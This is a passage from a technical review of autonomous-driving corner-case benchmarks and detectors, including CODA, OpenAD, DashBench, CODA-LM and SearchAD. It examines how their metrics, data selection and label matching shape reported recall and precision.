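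The filter can't account for the whole drop, because RetinaNet's 20% on the parts built without COPG is still only half its score on its home dataset. It may not even account for most of the gap between the parts. COMMON recall was higher on the ONCE part than on CODA as a whole for 16 of the 19 detectors tested, while NOVEL recall fell. (Li and colleagues write that all the reported values fell, which isn't true of COMMON recall.) If the filter were the main cause, COMMON recall should have fallen most, because any common object that COPG proposed in ONCE must have escaped a detector that was looking for common classes. The most likely explanation is that the novel objects differ. ONCE contributes cones and bollards, while KITTI contributes trailers, buses and recreational vehicles, which are large and resemble classes the detectors were trained on. Annotators also added many of the ONCE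 objects by hand, and those never went through the filter.

A detection needs the right label to count toward an ORIGIN score but not a CORNER score, which makes CORNER easier and hides part of the drop from ORIGIN to CORNER. For Cascade R-CNN trained on SODA10M, the 27.2% recall on common objects would contribute only 2.7 points to the CORNER score of 8.3%, even if those objects made up a tenth of CODA. The other 5.6 points must come mainly from boxes with a wrong label, including buses that the detector called trams. The averaging also differs. ORIGIN gives each class equal weight, whereas CORNER gives each object equal weight, so cones and other roadworks equipment dominate the CORNER score.

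The definition of NOVEL causes a similar problem. Detectors trained on BDD100K did best on novel objects, which Li and colleagues attribute to the dataset's longer class list. That list includes buses, motorcycles and traffic signs, which CODA counts as novel, so some of RetinaNet's 9.7% on NOVEL comes from detecting classes it was trained on. Waymo's labels don't distinguish between kinds of vehicle, so for detectors trained on Waymo, every "vehicle" box counts under both COMMON and NOVEL. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour those detectors.

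The experiment supports the conclusion that detectors trained on a short list of classes miss most objects outside it and do much worse on unusual examples of the listed classes. It isn't possible to determine exactly how much of the 43 points comes from each cause.

### A detector that can answer "unknown"

The experiment also included ORE, an early open-world detector built on Faster R-CNN. During training, it takes proposals that look like objects but overlap no label and uses them as examples of an "unknown" class instead of background. It then computes an energy score for each box and compares it with the typical scores of known and unknown objects.

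ORE's CORNER score was 8.3%, slightly above the plain Faster R-CNN's 6.8%, but its COMMON score was lower (18.5% against 23.9%). On NOVEL, where a box counts only if ORE marks it as unknown, it scored 3.4%. With a more lenient IoU threshold of 0.5, it correctly flagged 7.6% of novel objects, or about one in 13.

The gap between ORE's 3.4% recall on novel objects and its 8.3% recall overall suggests that it boxed many novel objects but gave them a known label. If common objects make up a tenth of CODA, ORE would need about 52% recall on them to reach 8.3% overall without such boxes, nearly three times its actual recall on them. So ORE had trouble telling known objects from unknown ones as well as finding them.

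Fitting ORE's energy scores takes extra labelled data, and in their appendix Li and colleagues list all of CODA, which was also the test set, among the data they used for this step. The fitting did not change the detector's weights, but the 3.4% if anything overstates how well ORE detects objects it has never seen before.

### Training on CODA's own labels

Li and colleagues tested two few-shot methods on the rare classes. With one labelled example for each of the 34 classes, the better method reached a class-agnostic AR of only 4.5%. A workshop competition later in 2022 showed that thousands of labelled images helped far more.

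SSLAD2022 ran the competition on the test half of CODA2022, the enlarged dataset. It ranked teams by the sum of four scores, each between 0 and 1: corner-case recall, recall on all objects, precision on all objects, and precision on the common classes. Class labels counted only toward the last score. Teams could train on SODA10M, ONCE, the image collection ImageNet-1k and the validation half of CODA2022.

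Zhao and colleagues won with a total of 3.09 and a corner-case recall of 80%. Without labels for novel classes, their best system scored 2.40. It combined a closed-set detector with an open-set one and trained on ten million unlabelled images, using boxes from an earlier version of the detector. Fine-tuning their best closed-set detector on the CODA2022 validation images instead raised the total to 3.07, and a further 400,000 machine-made labels added only 0.02.

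They also gained 0.13 in validation by renaming "tram" to "bus" in their output, the same gain as from augmenting the training images. A mismatch between class lists can therefore lower a detector's score as much as a real weakness in training.

In *SDGDet*, Xu, Ye and colleagues describe the third-placed entry, which used YOLOv5, an off-the-shelf one-stage detector, with one extra output class for all novel objects. Plain fine-tuning on the validation images gave a corner-case recall of 71%. Adding machine-made labels for novel objects in SODA10M raised this to 75%, and combining three models raised it to 76%. All of the top eight teams reached at least 71%.

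These figures are about six times the 12.8%, but the two results aren't directly comparable. In 2022 Li and colleagues tested how well detectors find objects they weren't trained to detect, while the competition mostly measured how well detectors find cones and barriers after training on thousands of images of them from the same source datasets. The test images also differ, since CODA2022 leaves out the KITTI and nuScenes parts. The competition rules refer to COCO's averages without naming the IoU thresholds, so the two recall figures may also be computed slightly differently.

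The leaderboard doesn't give a separate score for the 14 categories that occur only in the test half. If objects in these categories are rare, a detector could miss all of them and still reach 80% overall.

### Newer detectors

*Multimodal-Enhanced Objectness Learner for Corner Case Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2024) presents MENOL, a detector that reached a corner-case recall of 76.6% on the CODA validation set after training on about 5,000 labelled SODA10M images and only 100 from CODA. At CODA's average density, 100 images contain roughly 330 corner cases.

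MENOL is designed to learn what objects in general look like. A pretrained model first estimates a depth image and a surface-direction image from each photograph. A sofa and a car differ in colour and texture, but both stand out from the road in depth, so a detector that uses depth should be less likely to ignore the sofa. A second model, pretrained on about 1.3 million pairs of images and text, draws boxes around whatever it finds for the query "all objects". These boxes become training labels for the final detector. Xiao and colleagues report a corner-case recall of 55.7% when the box-drawing model used only photographs, 35.2% with only the depth and surface images, and 76.6% with both.

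The result is less impressive than it first appears because the final detector had already been trained on Objects365, a general collection of about 1.7 million images with boxes in 365 classes. Those classes include the traffic cone, which is CODA's most frequent "novel" class.

Xiao and colleagues report that MENOL beats ORE by 71.3 points. They list Faster R-CNN at 4.0% and ORE at 5.3%, the same figures that Li and colleagues published for the ONCE part of CODA, where neither detector had trained on any CODA boxes. If Xiao and colleagues copied those figures, their comparison mixes different test images as well as different training data. Two stronger detectors in the same table, OW-DETR at 43.2% and GOOD at 58.5%, give a more useful idea of MENOL's lead.

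Test and training images can also overlap. *OpenNet* (2023) teaches a detector new classes in stages using CODA2022, then tests it on the original CODA set. But 1,057 of the 1,500 original images are also in CODA2022. Unless the experiment left them out of training, the detector was trained on some of its test images.

MENOL is close to an open-vocabulary detector because part of it takes text as input. Xiao and colleagues argue that the usual form of open-vocabulary detection is poorly suited to corner cases, because classes such as "debris" and "misc" have no clear meaning for a model to match with an image. This argument is somewhat convincing for "misc", but much less so for a dog or a stroller, which are easy to name. OpenAD, a later dataset, tests open-vocabulary detectors directly.

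### Asking models to describe the scene

Vision-language models take images and text and answer in text, so they can respond to a strange object without a fixed list of classes. *Automated Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models on Self-Driving Corner Cases* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces CODA-LM, which adds text to the CODA2022 images to test these models. Large vision-language models drafted the text, and human annotators checked and corrected it.

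CODA-LM has three tasks. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *ECCV 2024 W-CODA*, define them as follows:

- In **general perception**, the model describes all potential obstacles in the image and explains why each affects driving. The obstacles fall into seven groups, such as vehicles, traffic cones and barriers.
- In **regional perception**, the model receives the position of one object, for example as a red rectangle drawn on the image. It describes the object and explains why it might matter.
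- In **driving suggestions**, the model recommends what the vehicle should do.

A text-only language model then grades each answer by comparing it with the reference text. The wording can differ, so "orange cone" and "traffic pylon" can both earn full marks. But if a model correctly mentions a dustbin that the reference leaves out, the grader can't confirm that the dustbin exists without the image.

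The first results came from CODA-VLM, a model that Chen, Li and colleagues trained for driving. They report that it performs about as well as GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model at the time, but scores 21% higher on regional perception. A 2024 competition drew 116 submissions, and Chen, Gao and colleagues report that the winner's final score was 13% higher than CODA-VLM's.

*Towards Safe Mobility* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives newer scores on a scale up to 10. Some papers, including *AppleVLM* (2026), use a scale up to 100.

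| Model | Parameters | Regional perception | General perception | Driving suggestions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTron-Drive | 8 billion | 7.66 | 5.15 | 5.68 | 6.16 |
| UniVLT | 7 billion | 7.25 | 5.18 | 5.62 | 6.02 |
| ReCogDrive | 8 billion | 6.94 | 5.08 | 5.58 | 5.87 |
| Qwen3-VL | 4 billion | 6.92 | 4.54 | 6.08 | 5.85 |
| InternVL2.5 | 8 billion | 6.04 | 3.91 | 5.22 | 5.06 |
| LLaVA-OV | 7 billion | 3.06 | 1.33 | 2.68 | 2.36 |

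The first three are driving models, and the others are general ones. UniVLT is Huang, Zhang and colleagues' model. Both it and RoboTron-Drive were trained on CODA-LM data, which RoboTron-Drive's developers expanded from 37,000 to 184,000 examples. Qwen3-VL had no such training and only half as many parameters, yet it scored almost as high overall and gave the best driving suggestions. All the models are small, so the scores are weak evidence of what the largest models can do.

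All ten models that Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested scored lower on general perception than on regional perception. The regional task marks the object with a red rectangle, while in the general task, as in real driving, the model has to find the object without one. The two tasks use different reference texts, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the pattern suggests that these models are better at recognising a strange object than at spotting it.

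CODA-LM is also becoming training data. *AppleVLM*, like UniVLT, uses it to fine-tune the language component of a driving system. Because the images, labels and texts are all public, readers increasingly need to check whether a high-scoring model was trained on the test data.

### DashBench and video

*Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (Manalu, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) introduced DashBench to test models on events that a single image can't show, such as a car drifting out of its lane or a load working loose. It has 1,709 dashcam clips in 88 categories. Of the categories, 46 are collisions and the rest are near misses, loss of control and other hazards. The clips come from MM-AU, a collection of accident videos, and RoadSocial, a collection of road videos from social media. They average 7.7 seconds, and each model normally sees 16 frames spread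 evenly over the clip.

Manalu and colleagues gave each model five prompts. The first two ask what is unusual and what is dangerous, and the third only asks for a detailed description. The fourth asks for a yes-or-no answer, with reasons, on whether anything unusual or dangerous is happening. The fifth begins by explaining what a corner case is.

OpenAI's o3 drafted the reference descriptions, with the hazard's category as a hint, and three annotators revised each one. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judges whether an answer matches the reference on the cause, the road users responsible and the timing. Its verdicts agreed closely with human verdicts on sampled answers from five models, with an average Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.96.

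The table gives the share of correct answers in percent. The average covers all the columns except the yes-or-no verdict.

| Model | Unusual | Dangerous | Description | Reasons | With definition | Average | Yes-or-no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.0 | 36.9 | 31.2 | 46.5 | 39.2 | 34.8 | 97.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.4 | 35.3 | 29.8 | 39.6 | 35.0 | 34.4 | 94.9 |
| Qwen3-VL (235 billion parameters) | 18.7 | 20.2 | 16.8 | 25.9 | 21.7 | 20.7 | 72.0 |
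| LLaVA-OV-RS (driving model) | 6.1 | 14.9 | 11.6 | – | 7.5 | 10.0 | – |

The best result across all 25 models and all prompts was GPT-5's, which explained 46.5% of the events correctly. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so the top scores are not those of the strongest models available when the benchmark appeared.

GPT-5 gave the right verdict on 98% of DashBench clips but the right reasons on only 47%. Manalu and colleagues see this as evidence that models can notice a hazard without understanding it. But the 98% is a poor measure of noticing, because every clip contains a hazard and a model that always answers "yes" would score 100%. DashBench has no ordinary clips, so it can't measure how often a model raises a false alarm. The scores for the reasons are more informative, because a model can't earn them by always giving the same answer.

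Showing the models only the hazardous part of a clip helped a little. Manalu and colleagues tried this on 823 clips in which the event took up less than half of the clip. GPT-5's average score rose from 34.4% to 38.2%, and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL gained less than a point. The main problem is therefore probably not that the models see too few frames of the event. GPT-5 got slightly worse at identifying what was unusual, perhaps because it could no longer compare the event with the ordinary driving before and after it.

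The best of the seven driving models averaged only 10%, while the small general-purpose Qwen3-VL averaged 18%. One of the seven, DriveMM, averaged 1.4%, yet under its later name, RoboTron-Drive, it has the highest average on CODA-LM in Huang, Zhang and colleagues' comparison. The two benchmarks differ in many ways, since CODA-LM uses single images of objects and the other uses videos of events. Even so, a model that ranks first on one and scores almost zero on the other has probably learned more about how CODA-LM's answers look than about hazards.

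### Describing a hazard is not locating it

If a tyre lies 40 metres ahead and a model answers "There is a tyre on the road, so slow down," the answer would probably score highly whether the tyre is in the vehicle's own lane or the next one. The planner needs the correct lane. To steer around the tyre, it also needs the tyre's position and width in metres, with an error well below the width of a lane. A detector's box provides at least the direction and apparent size, and lidar can add the distance. IoU measures how well the box fits the object, which a grader comparing two texts cannot do. In CODA-LM's regional task, the question already gives the object's position.

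A model can also describe a hazard correctly by inference. If three cars ahead swerve at the same spot, "an obstacle in the road" is a good guess even when the obstacle isn't visible. This is useful in driving, but it differs from detection, and a text score doesn't distinguish between them. Conversely, a closed-set detector can locate an object it can't describe, for example by putting a tight box around a sofa and labeling it "car".

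Huang, Zhang and colleagues have some direct evidence that models that are better at explaining driving scenes are not always better at locating objects in them. Besides CODA-LM, they tested models on images from roadside cameras in Singapore, where one task was to give the coordinates of motorcycles and pedestrians. RoboTron-Drive got an F1 score of 0.06 on this task, and InternVL2.5 got 0.00. (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.) Qwen3-VL got 0.62, although it ranked below RoboTron-Drive on CODA-LM. On a task that involved explaining risks across several of these camera images, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 0.14 out of 1, while an older 7-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 0.46 despite being worse at giving coordinates.

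The near-zero scores show that a good written description is weak evidence that a model can locate the object. They don't prove that these models would fail to locate a sofa 20 metres ahead, because people and motorcycles look very small from roadside cameras, and a slight error in the coordinates is enough to lose a match. Models trained on views from inside a vehicle are also at a disadvantage on roadside images.

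## Choosing scenes with a language model or inspecting every frame

CODA's search began with lidar clusters, so it tended to miss objects lying flat on the road. Two later projects looked for rare objects differently. OpenAD uses a multimodal language model, which takes images as well as text, to flag scenes containing something unusual. For SearchAD, people looked at all 423,798 images. SearchAD criticises both CODA and OpenAD for choosing scenes in advance, which it argues damages a test set.

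### How OpenAD was built

In *OpenAD*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2024) labelled 6,597 corner-case objects in 2,000 scenes from five driving datasets. The scenes also contain 13,164 common objects, such as cars, already labelled in the source datasets. Every object has a 2D box, a 3D box and a free-text label, and the labels fall into 206 classes.

Xia and colleagues did not want to start from lidar clusters because a laser scan alone isn't enough to detect some objects, such as cables and nails close to the road surface or signboards hanging on walls. CODA's pipeline would delete any points on a nail along with the ground points, and would probably put a sign and the wall behind it in one cluster.

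OpenAD's search instead starts from the camera image, with the source dataset's existing boxes drawn on it. The language model must say whether the drivable road has any object outside those boxes that might affect driving and, if so, name it. In an example on Xia and colleagues' poster, the model answered yes and named a trash can and a pole directly ahead.

This question limits what the filter can catch, because an overturned truck that already has a box labelled "truck" would not warrant a yes. OpenAD does contain unusual examples of common classes, such as cars with open doors, but annotators may have added those while labelling scenes flagged for another reason.

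People then discarded the false alarms and drew 2D boxes around the corner cases. Next, software clustered the lidar points with the same method as CODA's pipeline and looked for a cluster matching each 2D box. If it found one, it proposed a 3D box, which a person corrected. Otherwise, the annotator drew the 3D box by comparing several camera views. Lidar therefore affected how well a 3D box fit, but not whether the object entered the dataset.

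A language model also proposed the labels. Xia and colleagues gave it the image with a red box around one object and prompted it to name the object in at most three words. They also prompted it to check whether the object belonged to any class in each source dataset's list. In their test on 30 hard images, InternVL 1.5 did better than GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus. In the first version of the paper, they put the accuracy of the final model and prompt at about 65% on the hard images and 90% on the whole dataset. People checked the labels afterwards, so the finished dataset should have fewer errors.

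The models had particular trouble with open manholes and fallen wires, and tended to name a nearby object instead. A model that can't recognise a wire marked with a red box will probably often overlook an unmarked one during the search, even though objects like these were the reason for abandoning the lidar-first search.

The language model probably chose only 500 of OpenAD's 2,000 scenes, 250 each from Argoverse 2 and Waymo Open Dataset. The other 1,500 are almost certainly CODA's. Xia and colleagues list 1,057 scenes from ONCE, 309 from KITTI and 134 from nuScenes, which are exactly CODA's numbers, and the pipeline diagram in the first version of their paper includes an item called "CODA Scenes" alongside the language-model filter. The ONCE scenes, more than half of OpenAD, still have the gaps that CODA's lidar search left, although annotators may have boxed more objects in them.

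(If the nuScenes scenes are the same, CODA's description of them needs a correction. The poster puts 101 of the 134 in Boston and only 33 in Singapore, where Li and colleagues place them all.)

### A match needs a place and a name

OpenAD requires a suitable label as well as a well-placed box, whereas CODA's main score ignores labels. Because the labels are free text, an exact comparison would reject "trash bin" for an object labelled "trash can". Xia and colleagues therefore pass both labels through the text encoder of CLIP, the image-text model that also suggested classes for CODA. The encoder turns each label into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

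$$s = \frac{\mathbf{t}\cdot\mathbf{p}}{\lVert\mathbf{t}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{p}\rVert},$$

where $\mathbf{t}$ belongs to the true label and $\mathbf{p}$ to the predicted one. Identical labels score 1. The benchmark uses three thresholds for this similarity: 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

The 2D test uses the usual ten IoU thresholds for position, and the 3D test uses thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres on the distance between the centres of the two boxes. Average precision (AP) and average recall (AR) are means over all combinations of position and label thresholds (12 in 3D) and count at most 300 boxes.

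For example, a detector might label a trash can on the road "trash bin" and place the centre of its 3D box 0.8 metres off. The box passes three of the four distance thresholds. If CLIP gives "trash can" and "trash bin" a similarity of 0.93 (an invented figure), the box also passes all three label thresholds, so the object counts as found in nine of the 12 combinations.

A second detector returns the same box but labels it "traffic cone", with a similarity of 0.75. The label passes the 0.5 and 0.7 thresholds but not 0.9, so the object counts as found in six combinations. This near miss adds two thirds as much to total AR as the first detector's result.

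Xia and colleagues also report recall separately for classes labeled in a detector's training dataset ("seen") and for all others ("unseen"), using only the strictest label threshold, 0.9. At that threshold, the trash bin box passes at three of four distances, and the traffic cone box gets no credit.

The 4-metre distance threshold is wider than a typical lane, which is about 3.5 metres, so a box in the next lane can still count as a match for a tyre in the vehicle's own lane.

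Which objects are unseen depends on the training dataset, as the counts on Xia and colleagues' poster show:

| Training dataset | Objects in seen classes | Objects in unseen classes |
|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 | 18,220 | 1,541 |
| nuScenes | 14,739 | 5,022 |
| Waymo | 12,557 | 7,204 |
| ONCE | 10,706 | 9,055 |
| KITTI | 9,596 | 10,165 |

"Unseen" and "corner case" therefore mean different things. At least 1,575 of the 6,597 corner-case objects belong to seen classes for a detector trained on nuScenes, and at least 3,568 common objects belong to unseen classes for a detector trained on KITTI.

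### Scores on OpenAD

The table gives selected results, in percent, from the version of Xia and colleagues' paper presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. They host open 2D and 3D challenges on the evaluation platform EvalAI, where later entries may score higher. Scores for 2D and 3D boxes aren't comparable because the position thresholds differ.

| Detector | Boxes | AP | Total AR | nuScenes, seen | nuScenes, unseen | Other datasets, seen | Other datasets, unseen |
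|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-DETR (Swin-L) | 2D | 16.2 | 27.8 | 45.4 | 0.0 | 26.1 | 0.0 |
| YOLO-World v2 | 2D | 10.2 | 23.5 | 18.7 | 10.2 | 20.6 | 7.3 |
| Grounding DINO | 2D | 8.5 | 26.7 | 20.5 | 4.2 | 21.3 | 7.4 |
| Co-DETR with YOLO-World | 2D | 16.9 | 34.4 | 46.7 | 10.1 | 30.4 | 7.2 |
| BEVFusion | 3D | 15.6 | 33.5 | 59.9 | 0.0 | 20.6 | 0.0 |
| SparseBEV | 3D | 7.6 | 17.0 | 60.0 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 0.0 |
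| BEVFormer v2 | 3D | 14.6 | 33.1 | 56.6 | 0.0 | 27.2 | 0.1 |
| OpenAD-G | 3D | 15.1 | 34.5 | 14.5 | 11.2 | 26.5 | 17.0 |
| BEVFusion with OpenAD-G | 3D | 16.3 | 48.3 | 64.8 | 10.6 | 39.1 | 16.9 |

Co-DETR, BEVFusion, SparseBEV and BEVFormer v2 are closed-set detectors trained on nuScenes. SparseBEV and BEVFormer v2 use only cameras, while BEVFusion combines cameras and lidar. YOLO-World and Grounding DINO are open-vocabulary detectors with no extra training for this test.

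OpenAD-G is one of Xia and colleagues' systems. An existing 2D detector, GenerateU, draws boxes in the image and generates a label for each without a list of classes. A small network then uses lidar to help estimate the depth inside each 2D box and converts the box to 3D. Only this network needs 3D training data, so they could train it on ten common nuScenes classes and still apply it to other objects, such as a dog. In their tests, adding lidar raised total AR from 12.9% to 23.3%, and replacing a ready-made depth model with one trained for the task raised it to 34.5%.

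SparseBEV, which uses only cameras, finds 60% of nuScenes objects in the classes it was trained on, as many as BEVFusion does with lidar. On the other datasets, it finds 7.5% of objects in those classes. A likely cause is that a camera-only detector has to estimate distance partly from how large things look. Doubling a lens's focal length makes a car at 40 metres look as large as one at 20 metres did, so a detector trained only with the old lens may put its box many metres from the car.

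That can't be the whole explanation, because BEVFormer v2 also relies on cameras and keeps almost half of its recall, while CenterPoint, which uses only lidar, falls from 44% to 11%. Xia and colleagues also found that changes that improve a detector's score on nuScenes can lower it on the other datasets. Giving BEVStereo a larger image network raised its recall on seen nuScenes classes from 36.7% to 51.7% but lowered it on the other datasets from 16.2% to 13.1%. Testing on nuScenes alone would have revealed only the improvement. The other datasets also differ from nuScenes in their mix of objects, so not all of these drops come from new sensors.

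**Combining detectors.** General detectors such as YOLO-World do worse than closed-set ones on common classes in familiar surroundings, but they find some unseen objects. Xia and colleagues pooled the boxes from both kinds, put their confidence values on a common scale and removed duplicates (overlapping boxes with similar labels). This raised total AR in 3D from 33.5% for BEVFusion alone to 48.3%. The same pairing reached 53.4% when they trained the 3D converter on Waymo and KITTI as well as nuScenes, although those datasets also supply more than a quarter of the test scenes.

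AP rose only slightly, from 15.6% for BEVFusion alone to 16.3% for the pair. Pooling boxes can easily raise recall, but it also brings in the general detectors' mistakes, which could make a vehicle brake needlessly and endanger the traffic behind it. According to Xia and colleagues, these detectors often box things that are irrelevant to driving, such as the sky, or draw several boxes around parts of one object.

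The boxes aren't very precise either. Among those counted as correct, the average distance between the predicted and true centres is 0.73 metres for BEVFusion and 1.06 metres for OpenAD-G. An error of a metre can put a tyre at the edge of a lane when it lies in the middle.

### What the zeros mean

Every closed-set detector in the comparison scores zero or almost zero on unseen classes. The scoring rule makes these results nearly inevitable, so they don't show that the detectors miss unfamiliar objects. An object is unseen because no label on the detector's list fits it, so even a perfect box around it gets no credit.

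Total AR is weak evidence that some such boxes exist. BEVFusion finds 20.6% of objects in seen classes outside nuScenes and none in unseen classes, yet its total AR is 33.5%. The nuScenes scenes, where it does much better, make up only 7% of the benchmark, so they are unlikely to explain the gap. Most of the gap probably comes from the two lenient label thresholds, which give credit for boxes whose label is approximately right. Some of those boxes may well surround unseen objects.

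Xia and colleagues have a good reason to require labels, because a planner must account for whether an object might suddenly move, whether hitting it would do harm, and whether the area around it is passable. But the label matters less for emergency braking. Xia and colleagues don't report class-agnostic recall, which could be compared with the labelled recall to show how often detectors box an unseen object but mislabel it.

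*OV3D-Bench* (2026) does report location and naming separately. It covers seven open-vocabulary detectors that estimate 3D boxes from a single camera, and its main finding is that they fail more because of vocabulary than geometry. Its test data differ from OpenAD's, but this result makes it more plausible that detectors on OpenAD also locate many objects they can't name.

The label rule also lowers the scores of open-vocabulary detectors, though probably by less. Xia and colleagues gave these detectors the class names from all five source datasets, plus the general queries "object that affects traffic" and "others". A correct box found through either general query would presumably fail the label test, because neither phrase is very similar to "tyre".

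However, Argoverse 2's classes alone cover all but 1,541 objects in OpenAD. If the queries included all of those classes, at least 3,481 of the 5,022 objects in classes unseen in nuScenes had a suitable name among them. YOLO-World's recall of 10.2% on the unseen classes is therefore low even for a detector given suitable names for most of the objects.

### Looking at every image

Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues (2026) built *SearchAD* from 11 existing datasets, including Cityscapes, BDD100K, KITTI and nuScenes. They hired an annotation company to look for 90 rare classes in every image instead of using automatic selection. To limit repetition, they used only the front and rear cameras of nuScenes and the left camera of KITTI.

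The classes include animals, people such as firefighters and refuse collectors, loose objects such as wheelbarrows and office chairs, unusual vehicles and trailers, and whole-scene conditions such as fog. Cats and dogs qualify because they are rare in driving data. Annotators had to draw a box around every recognisable object in these classes unless something hid 90% or more of it.

The work took eight months. Annotators spent more than a minute on each image on average, and at least two reviews followed. Embacher and colleagues required over 98% accuracy in each batch and checked a random tenth of the data themselves. The training and validation images, about 345,000 in all, contain 513,265 boxes. (The conference page for *SearchAD* gives 64 classes and 386,000 boxes, presumably from an earlier stage of the project.)

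At one minute per image, a single pass over the collection takes about 7,000 hours, or 880 eight-hour working days. The million frames of ONCE would take about 2,100 days at the same pace. That is expensive, but it is less than half of the 5,000 days that ordinary labelling would take, and a car manufacturer could afford it. So the manual search that CODA's pipeline was built to avoid was feasible, at least for a fixed list of classes.

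The 30 rarest classes each appear in fewer than 250 of the 345,000 training and validation images, and some appear in fewer than 50.

### Searching for a rare object

SearchAD's benchmark tests image retrieval and doesn't require a model to draw boxes. Given a query such as "wheelbarrow", the model ranks all of the roughly 79,000 test images, ideally putting those that contain a wheelbarrow at the top. Engineers need this kind of search when they want more training examples of a rare object from their company's recordings. A query consists of either text (a few keywords and four descriptions) or five example images.

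The main metric is average precision (AP), computed over ranked images instead of boxes. If a class has two relevant images and a model ranks them first and tenth, its AP is (1/1 + 2/10)/2, or 60%. A second metric, R-precision, is the share of the top R results that are relevant, where R is the number of relevant images for the class. In this example it is 50%, because one of the top two results is relevant. The table shows the means over all 90 classes, in percent.

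| Model | AP, text queries | R-precision, text queries | AP, image queries | R-precision, image queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NARADIO | 14.3 | 17.9 | 8.3 | 10.6 |
| BLIP2, fine-tuned on SearchAD | 12.1 | 15.6 | 11.1 | 13.8 |
| NACLIP | 9.6 | 11.9 | 6.6 | 9.3 |
| BLIP2 | 9.1 | 11.9 | 8.0 | 10.8 |
| Grounding DINO | 5.3 | 6.5 | 7.6 | 10.5 |

Text queries worked better than example images for every model in the comparison except Grounding DINO. Fine-tuning BLIP2 on SearchAD's training images improved both kinds of search by about three points. Embacher and colleagues fine-tuned it without using the bounding boxes or adjusting any settings, so further improvement is probably possible.

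Much of the difficulty comes from the objects' small size. When Embacher and colleagues split the objects into thirds by size, BLIP2's AP with text queries was 13.5% for the largest third and 1.5% for the smallest. BLIP2 shrinks every image to 224 × 224 pixels, so a wheelbarrow 28 pixels wide in a photograph 2,048 pixels wide would shrink to about three pixels. NARADIO takes images of up to 1,024 × 1,024 pixels and compares the query with each of 4,096 patches rather than with a summary of the whole scene, so it is less likely to miss a small object.

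Cropping the image also helps. Embacher and colleagues took region proposals from Faster R-CNN before it classified them and had BLIP2 process each region separately. This raised AP with image queries from 8.0% to 12.5%. They chose raw proposals because a detector's final output tends to leave out unknown objects, treating them as background.

Other mistakes were about meaning. Searches for cows returned traffic signs with a cow on them, and a search for fog returned pictures taken through a dirty windscreen. Grounding DINO was sensitive to wording. For the query "rollator" (a walking frame with wheels), it scored the real rollator below 0.23 and a car in front 0.43. The sentence "A person walking with their rollator" worked better. *OV3D-Bench* also reports that open-vocabulary detectors are sensitive to how much detail a prompt contains.

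Scores vary widely between classes. The best AP is 61% for traffic cones but 0.2% for office chairs, about what a model would get if it ranked the only relevant image 480th. Some of this variation is due to chance. In the smaller validation set, several models scored 100% on firefighters because they ranked one image of a group of firefighters first, while NACLIP scored 3.3%, which corresponds to ranking it 30th. Every class counts equally toward the mean, so a single image can shift a model's overall score by about one point.

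### The case against pre-selection

Embacher and colleagues say that in datasets like CODA and OpenAD, pre-selection makes rare classes too common and permanently excludes difficult cases, and automatic labelling leads to inconsistent classes.

Embacher and colleagues counted how many images per 100,000 contain each class. CODA's classes are about ten times rarer than the common classes of BDD100K, and many of SearchAD's are ten times rarer still. Part of the difference between SearchAD and CODA must come from the choice of classes, since only SearchAD includes deer statues. Comparing the same classes in both datasets would be more informative.

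How often an object appears in a dataset can change a model's precision without changing its recall. Suppose a model finds 80% of the images with a dog and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Among 100,000 ordinary images, 50 of them with a dog, it flags 40 correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so its precision is 4%. In a selected set of 1,500 images, again with 50 dog images, it flags the same 40 correctly but only about 15 wrongly, so its precision is 73%, while its recall is still 80%.

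The criticism is therefore decisive for retrieval, where the difficulty is finding a few images among very many. It also applies to any claim about how often a vehicle would brake unnecessarily. It matters little for CODA's main score, which measures recall.

The object frequencies in SearchAD depend on how its 11 source datasets were collected, although Embacher and colleagues describe the data as unfiltered. One source, ACDC, is a collection of adverse conditions, and another, Lost and Found, contains small obstacles on the road. A quarter of the images come from a Mapillary dataset of traffic signs, which supplies 76% of the training images with caravan trailers, so the frequencies don't measure how often a given car will encounter a caravan.

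The most serious of the three objections is that nobody labels a scene the filter misses, so the omission can't be detected from the benchmark. This applies equally to the 90% of ONCE that CODA's pipeline discarded and to scenes in which OpenAD's language model flagged nothing. The missed objects are probably harder than average to detect, because a model has already missed them.

SearchAD's low retrieval scores suggest that the loss could be large, but they don't measure it. Its models rank whole images by similarity to a query, while OpenAD's filter answers a question about each image, which may work better or worse. KITTI and nuScenes are in both collections, so one could test this directly by putting OpenAD's question to a language model for each of their images and counting how many of the animals and pallets on the road in SearchAD's labels it flags. Neither paper reports this test.

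In the preview release of OpenAD, Embacher and colleagues found "Traffic cone", "Cone", "Cones" and "Construction Cone" as separate classes. Xia and colleagues had people check the labels, but each of these is correct for a traffic cone, so checking one object at a time wouldn't reveal the duplicates. OpenAD's count of 206 classes is therefore too high. CODA has 34 classes for nearly as many corner-case objects, and the two datasets seem to share most of their scenes. Outsiders can't count the duplicates, because Xia and colleagues keep the full list of classes secret to stop developers from preparing for it.

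There doesn't seem to be a published reply to these criticisms. The NeurIPS version of OpenAD came out before SearchAD and still gives 206 classes. Xia and colleagues do offer a partial answer in it, arguing that comparing labels by their CLIP similarity solves the problem of synonyms. This is plausible for total AR, which uses lenient thresholds. The seen and unseen scores use only a threshold of 0.9, at which a detector that outputs "traffic cone" may or may not get credit for an object labelled "Construction Cone".

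### What SearchAD leaves out

Inspectors who look at every image may still miss objects outside the list of 90 classes. The list has no class for tyres, sofas, mattresses or loose vehicle parts, all of which turn up in debris crashes. Embacher and colleagues added a few catch-all labels, including one for other movable objects, but the benchmark excludes them. OpenAD's filter can at least flag an object that nobody anticipated.

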